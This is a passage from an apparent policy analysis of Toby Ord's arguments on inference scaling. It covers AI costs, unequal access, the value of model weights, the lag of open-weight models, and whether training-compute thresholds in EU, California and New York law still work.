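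Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made swarms less useful for AI research and reduced the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the returns could improve as developers learn to get agents to coordinate, since groups can sometimes do things that no single agent could.

The comparison with a single agent may also change for very long tasks. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Ord gives the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 1 million tokens. Past that point, the software has to replace the model's earlier working with a summary. In a forum comment, Ord guesses that the gains from longer thinking would then slow a little, which could make a swarm competitive with a single agent on total tokens. Ten agents could each write 900,000 tokens without reaching the limit,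 but reading one another's full working would exceed it, so they would also have to rely on summaries. He thinks the effect is probably real but hard to measure, because the scaling curves he has seen stop before 1 million tokens.

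## Who gets access to powerful AI, and how soon

The cost of running a model affects who can use it and how soon. In February 2025, Ord predicted what would happen if companies put most of their additional compute into inference-at-deployment. A new model would start work in fewer copies, and the first human-level systems would be expensive. Stolen or openly published weights (the trained parameters, which are all anyone needs to run the model on their own chips) would be worth less. Richer users would get better answers, companies' costs would rise with each customer, and the industry would have less need for giant data centres. He softened some of these predictions in October. Companies have since increased all three uses of compute, so events up to late 2026 only partly test the predictions.

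### When running a model costs more than training it

These predictions depend on how a model's lifetime compute is split between training and use. In Ord's formula, use takes more compute than pre-training once the model has generated more tokens for users than it was trained on. With his figures, this happens after ten trillion tokens, or ten billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

A thousand tokens is short for a reasoning model. The table shows how the threshold changes as answers get longer. The last column gives the threshold at which the compute spent on use exceeds that spent on pre-training and post-training combined. It assumes that post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI reported for Grok 4.

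| Tokens per answer | Answers needed to overtake pre-training | Answers needed to overtake all training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 200 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 20 million |

Ord told 80,000 Hours that inference scaling could change the structure of the AI industry, making it less like software and more like manufacturing. A word processor costs a great deal to write but almost nothing to copy, so the best product tends to take most of the market. A company that makes hammers pays for materials for each one, which leaves room for several manufacturers. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that more of the profit would then go to whoever sells the scarce input, which for AI means the chip makers.

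Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That total includes research and training, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on each additional customer. Smaller companies have found a place in the market, but mostly with models that rank just below the best. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were all closed (their developers keep the weights private), and the next four were all open.

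Ord's prediction about data centres has the least support so far. During training, chips have to exchange results constantly, so companies put them in one place. But a company can answer different customers' questions in different cities, because the questions don't depend on each other. Ord expected this to ease the problem of finding enough electricity at a single site. It would also make it harder for governments to track AI development by monitoring the largest data centres, and would weaken export controls on chips and rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

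Companies are still building enormous sites. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times the estimated computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Governments can therefore still learn a good deal from watching large sites. This is consistent with Ord's reasoning, because he was describing a world in which training runs had stopped growing.

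### How many copies can start work at once

Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run it. Amodei has estimated that this would let millions of copies work at the same time. Ord considers the number of copies key for governance, because it limits how much effect a new model can have in its first days. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

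Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company's chips can generate 100 million tokens a second. They can finish 100,000 tasks a second if each task takes 1,000 tokens, but only 1,000 if each takes 100,000, so they do 1% as much work per day. We could also describe this as the same number of copies of the AI working 100 times more slowly. Amodei thinks AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed, so this slowdown would bring it to human speed at best.

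Ord gives the 1% as a comparison with an equally powerful model that got its ability from pre-training, but his own rules of thumb imply a higher figure. In his February essay, he suggests counting each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pre-training. A hundredfold increase in inference is then equivalent to 10^1.4, or about 25 times the pre-training. Scaling pre-training 25-fold normally means using about five times as many parameters, so each token takes five times as much compute. The inference-scaled model could therefore do about 5% as many tasks as the pre-trained one.

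The supply of chips has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. At that rate, it would take about three years for hardware alone to make up for a hundredfold increase in inference. As of October 2026, Epoch AI's upper estimate of how many agents could soon exist was nearly 2 billion (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

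That upper estimate assumes the agents run on models that need little compute. If a leading model needed 50 times as much compute per agent, the same chips could support only 40 million agents. Ord's point therefore still applies to the best model on its release day, even though the total number of agents is likely to be very large.

### How fast prices fall

Each tenfold increase in compute that goes into inference could make a system up to ten times as expensive to run. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagines a system that costs $10,000 an hour because its ability comes from inference, but would have cost $1 an hour if that ability had come from pre-training. Few people would use it at first, but new groups would start using it as the price fell, perhaps halving every few months, so society would encounter it gradually. Governments could also study it early. Ord suggests that a six-hour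 demonstration before the United Nations General Assembly might be worth $6 million.

The software agents in the previous section largely skipped this expensive stage, since they typically cost about 3% of what a person would. For work that starts out expensive, how soon more people get access depends largely on how quickly the price falls. Epoch AI objected most strongly to Ord on this point in February 2026, estimating that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5–10 each year.

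One of its examples was the FrontierMath result mentioned earlier, in which the cost of matching o4-mini's score fell threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI gives several reasons for such declines. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation) and teach models to reason more concisely. Chips and the software that runs on them also keep improving.

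In September, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) raised Epoch AI's estimate of how fast AI prices fall to 13 times a year. It tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, for example, fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at a rate of 75 times a year, and slowed to 4.7 times a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

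Other researchers have found slower price declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that prices fell by a factor of 5–10 a year, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Two studies of prices per token, statistically adjusted for quality, give lower figures still. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a fall of 71% a year, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds about 40%.

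Epoch AI illustrated its February estimate with an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. The table below shows how that price would fall at each rate. For the last row, we assume that the rate of decline slows steadily over the two years.

| Rate of decline | Price after one year | Price after two years | Time to reach $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year (per token) | $30,000 | $18,000 | 9 years |
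| 71% a year (per token) | $14,500 | $4,200 | 3.7 years |
| 5 times a year | $10,000 | $2,000 | 2.9 years |
| 10 times a year | $5,000 | $500 | 2 years |
| 13 times a year | $3,800 | $300 | 1.8 years |
| 75 times a year, slowing to 4.7 | $1,300 | $140 | 1.4 years |

The rates differ so much partly because Epoch AI's figure is for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu estimates how list prices across the whole market vary with ability. Epoch AI's figure also includes any saving from using fewer tokens, which Zhu's price per token misses. Half of the total decline Zhu found came in February and September 2025, when companies released cheap new models. He also tried to measure the price per completed task, but his data weren't sufficient to establish a decline or test Epoch AI's figure.

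Buyers who stay with the same model save little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the prices of models already on sale fell only 14% a year on average. Weighted by use, they rose by about 11%, because promotional offers on two popular models ended. Epoch AI's method is the better guide to how soon an ability becomes affordable, since a new buyer can choose any model on the market.

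Even so, there are reasons to expect the cost of doing real work to fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that businesses also pay for retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Another reader asked how much of the price decline came from investors covering AI companies' losses. Ord expects prices to reach a floor eventually, though nobody knows how low it will be.

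Ord's picture of gradual arrival already assumed that prices would halve every few months, and a thirteenfold annual decline halves them about every three months. The new estimates change the length of the transition. A system that starts at $10,000 an hour would cost less than $100 an hour within two years, which gives governments little time to study it and pass laws.

### The best model keeps getting more expensive

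The price of a given ability can fall while the price of the best available ability rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They explain that if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

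Suppose running a benchmark on today's best model costs $100. If the reported cost trends continue, matching today's score in a year will cost $10–20, while running the benchmark on next year's best model will cost $300–1,800. A hospital that needs a fixed level of accuracy will benefit from falling prices, but a hedge fund that has to stay ahead of its competitors will keep paying more.

The upward trend is less certain than the downward one, because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders. It may also stop once a benchmark is nearly solved. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the o3 preview's score at a tiny fraction of the cost. But by the time a benchmark is nearly solved, someone who needs the best model for hard problems will probably have moved on to a harder one.

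### Better answers for richer users

Ord illustrates the loss of equal access with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the street corner drink the same Coca-Cola. AI was similar for a while, because anyone could use OpenAI's best model for $20 a month. OpenAI then introduced a subscription at ten times the price for the version that used the most inference. Ord expected more tiers like this because companies couldn't afford to provide so much inference at the old price.

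Ord wasn't sure that more expensive subscription tiers would pay. Suppose 10,000 customers pay $20 a month, or $200,000 in total. If a fifth of them would pay ten times as much, the $200 tier brings in $400,000, and if a fifth of those would pay $2,000, the next tier brings in $800,000. If only a twentieth move up each time, the two higher tiers bring in $100,000 and $50,000. In the second case, selling more inference per customer would not raise the money for the next round of chips.

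By July 2026, the choice of model mattered more to many businesses than the choice of subscription. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. For such tasks, a rich customer gains almost nothing by paying more.

A large budget also helps more with some harder tasks than with others. Ord expected inference to help most with problems whose answers a computer can check and with work that takes people a long time. Gundlach and colleagues tested how quickly models improved when users could spend only a limited amount. On AIME, a maths competition, a model that cost $0.10 to test did about as well as a model costing $1.00 had done three months before, so users with a tenth of the budget were about three months behind.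 They were at a more lasting disadvantage on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, where progress within tight budgets had levelled off and much of the improvement went to people who could pay for it.

This kind of inequality might shrink if prices keep falling. If they fall 13-fold each year, someone with a tenth of the budget waits about eleven months for the same result, and someone with a hundredth waits nearly two years. But some advantages last even after everyone else catches up. A trader who learns something a year early will have profited before others learn it, and an attacker who finds a security flaw first can use it before anyone fixes it.

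Ord worries most about access that companies never sell to the public. An AI company could use a million times the usual amount of inference on a few questions of its own, or let its government do so, while the public used the ordinary version. When everyone had the same $20 subscription, outsiders could assume that a company's staff were at most a few months ahead of them. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their best internal systems can do.

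### Why model weights still matter

In February 2025, Ord argued that inference scaling would make stolen weights less valuable. If pre-training stayed at GPT-4's level, a thief would save only the cost of training such a model, which was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the cost for anyone running the model on a commercial scale. Open-weight models would be less valuable for the same reason, since their users would have to supply their own compute.

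In the October revision, Ord softened his claim about the weights, calling them only "somewhat" less important. He added that some people who misuse a model don't need to run it at scale. Someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons may need good answers to only a few questions, and can afford to spend heavily on each one. Inference scaling helps this person because it lets more models reach the necessary level.

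The table compares the two cases using Ord's formula and his figures for a model of GPT-4's size, which took about 10^25 operations to pre-train. It leaves out post-training. The last column shows how much of the total compute someone avoids by already having the weights.

| Use | Tokens written | Compute to run the model | Share of total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, at great length | 1 billion | 10^21 | 99.99% |
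| 10 billion answers of 1,000 tokens | 10 trillion | 10^25 | 50% |
| 10 billion answers of 100,000 tokens | 1,000 trillion | 10^27 | 1% |

Ord's original argument is right for a large company serving the public (the last row). But a criminal group or an intelligence agency is more likely to be in the first row, where the weights account for nearly all the value. Ord also assumed that pre-training had stopped growing. If training runs did grow again in 2026, as some evidence suggests, the newest models' weights took more compute to produce, and a thief wouldn't have to pay for it.

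In July 2026, heavy spending on one problem led to the discovery of a weakness in HAWK, then a candidate to become a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the right source. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

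Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the attack exposed no one's data. But $100,000 is a trivial sum for a government and within reach of many criminal groups. Training a leading model costs far more, so for a group that wanted to do this kind of work privately, obtaining the weights would be the main expense. The attack is a real counterpart to the hypothetical $100,000 query mentioned earlier, although we don't know what a smaller budget would have achieved.

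If the cost of such research falls as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, a year later the same attack would cost about $7,700. Attackers' lack of money would then protect very few targets, and much would depend on who had a sufficiently capable model.

### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models give everyone the weights without any theft, so it matters how far they lag behind closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days they take to match a score that a closed model has already reached. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its index of general capability, and Mozilla uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

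| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

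The private benchmarks are probably the fairest test, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. On them, open models are eight months behind, twice the usual figure of four. Mozilla also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla notes that the gap reopens with each round of new releases.

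People who want to run a powerful model at home wait longer. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind the frontier. These models are much smaller than the leading open models, most of which need a rented server.

Businesses are using open models more, although Ord had expected these models to become less attractive. Augusto Marietti, the head of the software company Kong, told Axios that their use had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship closed models were "too expensive". Mozilla lists an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and costs 30% as much.

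High inference costs may be one reason for this. Ord compared an open model that needs a lot of inference with an equally capable one that doesn't, and users would prefer the second. In practice, they choose between open and closed models that both need a lot of inference. The closed model's customers also pay for that compute, at a price its developer sets. Any company can run an open model and sell access to it, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of the chips. The more tokens each task needs, the more a customer saves by avoiding the developer's markup.

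The risks haven't fallen much either. Anthropic's Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. If open models lag by four to ten months, ones with similar benchmark scores would arrive between August 2026 and February 2027. A model with similar scores might still be unable to find an attack like the one on HAWK, and Axios reports that Amodei put China 6–12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But once a capable enough open model is released, its developer can't withdraw it or refuse to serve an attacker, and anyone with the money can run it for as long as a problem requires.

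## Whether legal thresholds based on training compute still work

The EU, California and New York decide which AI models need extra scrutiny by the amount of compute used to train them. They don't count the compute customers use to run a model afterwards. Running a small model for 10,000 times as long on a question doesn't change the amount counted, however much its answers improve. Ord thought in February 2025 that this might make the whole approach unworkable, but by October he thought it was only a complication.

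### Why lawmakers count training compute

A regulator would ideally look at what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the EU starts with compute instead. General-purpose models have so many uses that the Commission thought it couldn't write a precise list of the capabilities that matter. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of data it learned from into one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. For many language models, the formula is

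compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model of GPT-4's size, using Ord's figures of a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens. Ord's own formula leaves out the factor of six. The omission doesn't affect his comparisons, but it matters for a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Developers can also estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities they could test. They have to reserve chips before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. If the model will pass the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

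A high threshold also exempts most developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the threshold as a trigger for identifying models that might be dangerous enough to need reporting and testing. Ord cites two 2024 papers that disagree about how well this works. In one, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as the best first filter available, though they didn't want regulators to rely on it alone when deciding which safety measures a model needs. In the other, Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for fixed thresholds to work well. The Commission's view is closer to Heim and Koessler's, since it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now.

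### The rules as of December 2026

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, shows that the year's amendments did not change this threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

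The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can challenge this by arguing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate models below the threshold if they may pose systemic risks.

California's SB 53 covers models trained using more than 10^26 operations (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). It also sets a revenue threshold for companies. According to BillTrack50's summary, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents.

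New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced this definition with California's. They also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one. New York's financial regulator will enforce the law and can write further rules, an authority that DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls "broad". This authority may matter if the definitions quickly become outdated.

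President Biden's 2023 executive order also set a federal threshold, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Trump's order can't repeal the California and New York laws by itself, but it makes their future less certain.

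### Which compute counts

The thresholds cover more than pre-training. The EU counts the compute used for nearly everything a developer does to improve a model before release, and it treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. Thresholds that covered only pre-training would be much weaker, since companies have moved so much of their spending to RL.

| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU threshold? |
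|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and RL | Yes |
| Writing private training data with another model, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Writing training data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the larger model that wrote the data | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers during RL | No |
| Safety tests and research experiments | No |
| Answering customers' questions | No |

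California's definition also counts RL, fine-tuning and other material modifications. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for RL, the even split xAI reported for Grok 4. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds California's threshold, though neither stage would alone. So shifting compute from pre-training to RL does not take a model outside these laws. They count most of what Ord calls inference-during-training, but not inference-at-deployment.

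Legal thresholds can miss much of the compute behind a model trained on another model's output. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training data. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so this uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including the new data, which uses another 6 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. If the larger model matches Ord's figures for GPT-4, its training took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, none of which counts toward the smaller model's total.

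The result changes if the developer keeps only the best data. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts toward the threshold. At that rate, producing the trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the smaller model over the threshold before its own training began. The rule therefore covers developers who use a lot of inference to make very good data.

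A second gap concerns outsiders who modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, they usually take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor's Composer 1.5, which used more compute for RL than its underlying model used for pre-training, would easily pass that threshold. But DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero used only 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute, so an outsider could turn an ordinary open-weight model into a reasoning model and stay below the threshold. The Commission describes the one-third figure as indicative, however, and its underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or risks have changed significantly, which may well be true of a new reasoning model.

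### What 10,000 times the inference buys

In February 2025, Ord converted inference into an equivalent amount of pre-training with a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, that then gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four extra orders of magnitude should make it perform like a model trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP. That is about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. In theory, a model too small for either law to cover would therefore perform like one well above both thresholds.

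The 0.7 is a round figure from the middle of a range. Ord's sources suggest that using ten times as much inference compute has the same effect as using about 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute, or 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more. The table shows how his example changes across that range.

| Value of one order of magnitude of inference | Effective training compute with 10,000 times the inference | Inference needed to match 10^25 | Inference needed to match 10^26 |
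|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^26 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | 6 × 10^26 | 27 times | 720 times |
| 1.0 | 10^28 | 10 times | 100 times |

If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the most expensive entry in the table costs $100. That is little obstacle for someone with a single important question.

The plateaus are a bigger problem for the example than the choice of 0.7. In the October version, Ord says the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so the example's four orders of magnitude are near or past the limit of what the evidence supports. He had granted in February that most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute might be wasted on a GPT-4-level model. He expected higher plateaus because OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But those are different models, and OpenAI had trained o3 with more RL. The o3 preview's two settings differed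 in cost by a factor of only about 175.

AISI's later tests show that the benefit of extra inference depends heavily on the task. Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, hardly rose when the token limit was increased 625-fold, which by Ord's rule should equal about 90 times the pre-training. On the hacking tasks, a twentyfold increase made the best models' time horizon about seven times as long. Hacking is one of the abilities that regulators worry about most, so the poor result in medicine isn't very reassuring. But the difference between tasks does mean that no single number can convert inference into training compute for a whole model.

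The RL that teaches a model to use long answers counts as training, but it can take little compute. If it added 3.75% to earlier training compute, as it did for R1-Zero, the total for the model in Ord's example would rise from 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting RL toward the thresholds therefore closes one way around them, but not the one in Ord's example.

Other writers reached similar conclusions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), published the same month as Ord's essay, warned that inference-time reasoning could undermine rules that treat the scale of pre-training as a bottleneck. In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 poster for the machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi calls the problem "threshold decoupling" and argues that small models with long inference can match frontier models while escaping the stricter rules. It is plausible that they can match a frontier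 model answering at ordinary length, but much less so if the frontier model also gets extra inference.

### From "breaking" to "complicating"

Ord's February essay has a section called "Breaking the strategy of AI governance via compute thresholds". In the October version, the heading begins with "Complicate" instead, and he adds that regulators don't necessarily have to abandon the thresholds. Both versions use the same example of the 10^24 model, but the October one adds that models with large training runs benefit from inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be ones that used a lot of training compute.

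Ord's own rule, that ten times the inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, implies that a model trained with more compute keeps a lead when inference is scaled up. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 10^26 both get 10,000 times the inference, both gain 2.8 orders of magnitude, and the larger one stays a hundredfold ahead. The larger model costs more to run, so it is fairer to give them the same budget. A hundredfold increase in training compute normally means about ten times as many parameters, so the smaller model can write ten times as many tokens for the same money. This cuts the larger model's lead from 100-fold to about 20-fold. Even if each order of magnitude of inference were worth a full order of magnitude of training compute, the larger model would still be ten times ahead.

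Someone who could use either model would therefore choose the larger one for a hard problem, unless it reached its plateau first. This suits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", a standard that rises as the best models improve. Regulators who want to identify the current leading models can still find most of them by looking for large training runs.

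This is less reassuring for anyone worried about a particular danger. Suppose a model needs an effective 10^26 FLOP (an invented figure) to help design a weapon. A small model that reaches this level through inference is just as dangerous whether or not a larger one has moved further ahead. It may be more dangerous, since its weights are more likely to be public. Ord wrote in his February essay that thresholds were supposed to separate systems that could be dangerous from those that couldn't, and his original worry still applies to that purpose.

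Training compute is also a poor guide to how the most capable models rank. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index despite a worse pre-training loss. This matters little for a law with a single threshold, since models like these can all be above it, but it would matter a great deal for a law whose requirements became stricter as training compute increased.

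### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms may have done more to weaken the thresholds than longer thinking has. Biden's order set the figure of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and both state laws still use it. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, results that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take a 27th as much, about 4 × 10^24, three years later. By Ord's rule, a user would need about 110 times the inference to get the same improvement and would have to pay for it with every answer, while better algorithms give it to everyone at no extra cost per answer.

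By McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They are therefore not "frontier models" under California's law, though they may well be above the EU's lower threshold. A 10^26 threshold intended to cover the leading models of the future would thus miss most of one leading company's range.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as chips get cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that compute thresholds will cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Many of these will be far behind the leading models by then. Raising the threshold would exclude them but miss more small models that are capable, and lowering it would do the reverse, so no single threshold solves both problems.

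The EU can change its training compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and it lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It doesn't list inference, but the listed reasons are only examples.

### How regulators could adapt

Ord's two versions discuss four ways to deal with inference scaling, and each would cover different models.

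| Change | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count customers' inference | Small models that someone runs at great length | Open-weight models on private computers |
| Add a lower threshold for reasoning models | Small models trained to think for a long time | Capable models below the second line |
| Test capabilities with large inference budgets | Dangerous abilities in a model of any size | Models that nobody tests, and abilities that need a still larger budget |
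| Regulate companies instead of models | Smaller and unreleased models from large developers | Capable models from small developers |

Ord rejects the first change, and he seems right to. He writes that current rules aim "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can't know how long customers will run the model. Under this change, the same model would be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. If the weights were open, the developer would never find out which users had crossed the threshold.

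He is more open to a second threshold. Under this approach, the law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developer had trained it to use a lot of inference. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is a partial precedent. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it set a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuned versions of models the bill already covered, so it would not have covered a small model with new reasoning skills.

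Ord's lower threshold would cover very many models. Some developers now train even small models on 36 trillion tokens, according to the Commission's worked examples. At that scale, a model with fewer than 5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, can pass 10^24 FLOP. A model the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B would use about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Covering that model makes sense if the concern is inference, since it matched the o3 preview's high-compute score on ARC-AGI-1. But reasoning is now a standard feature, so the second condition would exclude few models, and the law would lose the main advantage of a high threshold. A lower threshold might still work if it only required developers to notify the regulator and run a few tests.

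Capability tests address the problem more directly. In October, Ord noted that regulators could identify worrying models by testing them with large inference budgets. He thought the EU could do this under its existing power to designate models, but California would need to change SB 53. Ord also says the EU's Code of Practice, which is for developers whose models are already above the threshold, requires them to account for inference compute when they assess risk. Developers don't have to follow the code if they can show that they comply in another way. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official technical standard would.

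Test results depend heavily on the budget. A regulator that had run AISI's hacking tasks only at the smaller token limit would have put the best models' time horizon at two hours instead of 14. Some real attacks would justify a far larger budget. If a tester spent $100,000 on each of AISI's 78 hacking tasks, which is what the attack on HAWK cost, the bill would be $7.8 million per model. A leading company could afford that, but many smaller developers couldn't.

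Falling prices give testers another reason to spend more than attackers can today. At the rate of decline Epoch AI estimates, a $100,000 test shows roughly what someone will be able to do for $7,700 a year later. A test limited to what attackers can spend today would give no advance warning. That warning matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw them after release.

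The EU's designation power has a practical weakness. Under the guidelines, a developer must notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold or if it makes a large enough modification to a model that already counts as a systemic risk. A small model that performs unusually well with long inference meets neither condition, so the Commission would have to discover it some other way. The extra duties would begin only once the Commission had told the developer that it had designated the model. By then, anyone could have downloaded an open-weight model. A cheap remedy would be to routinely test new open-weight models below the threshold, at least in hacking and biology, without waiting for a notification.

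Rules that apply to companies avoid the need to classify every model. Ord sees this approach as a possible answer to his concern about models that companies keep to themselves, and cites a 2025 paper on it by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy think tank. California and New York have partly adopted it through their revenue tests, but both still use training compute to decide which companies to consider. Under the definition in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a frontier model, which takes more than 10^26 operations.

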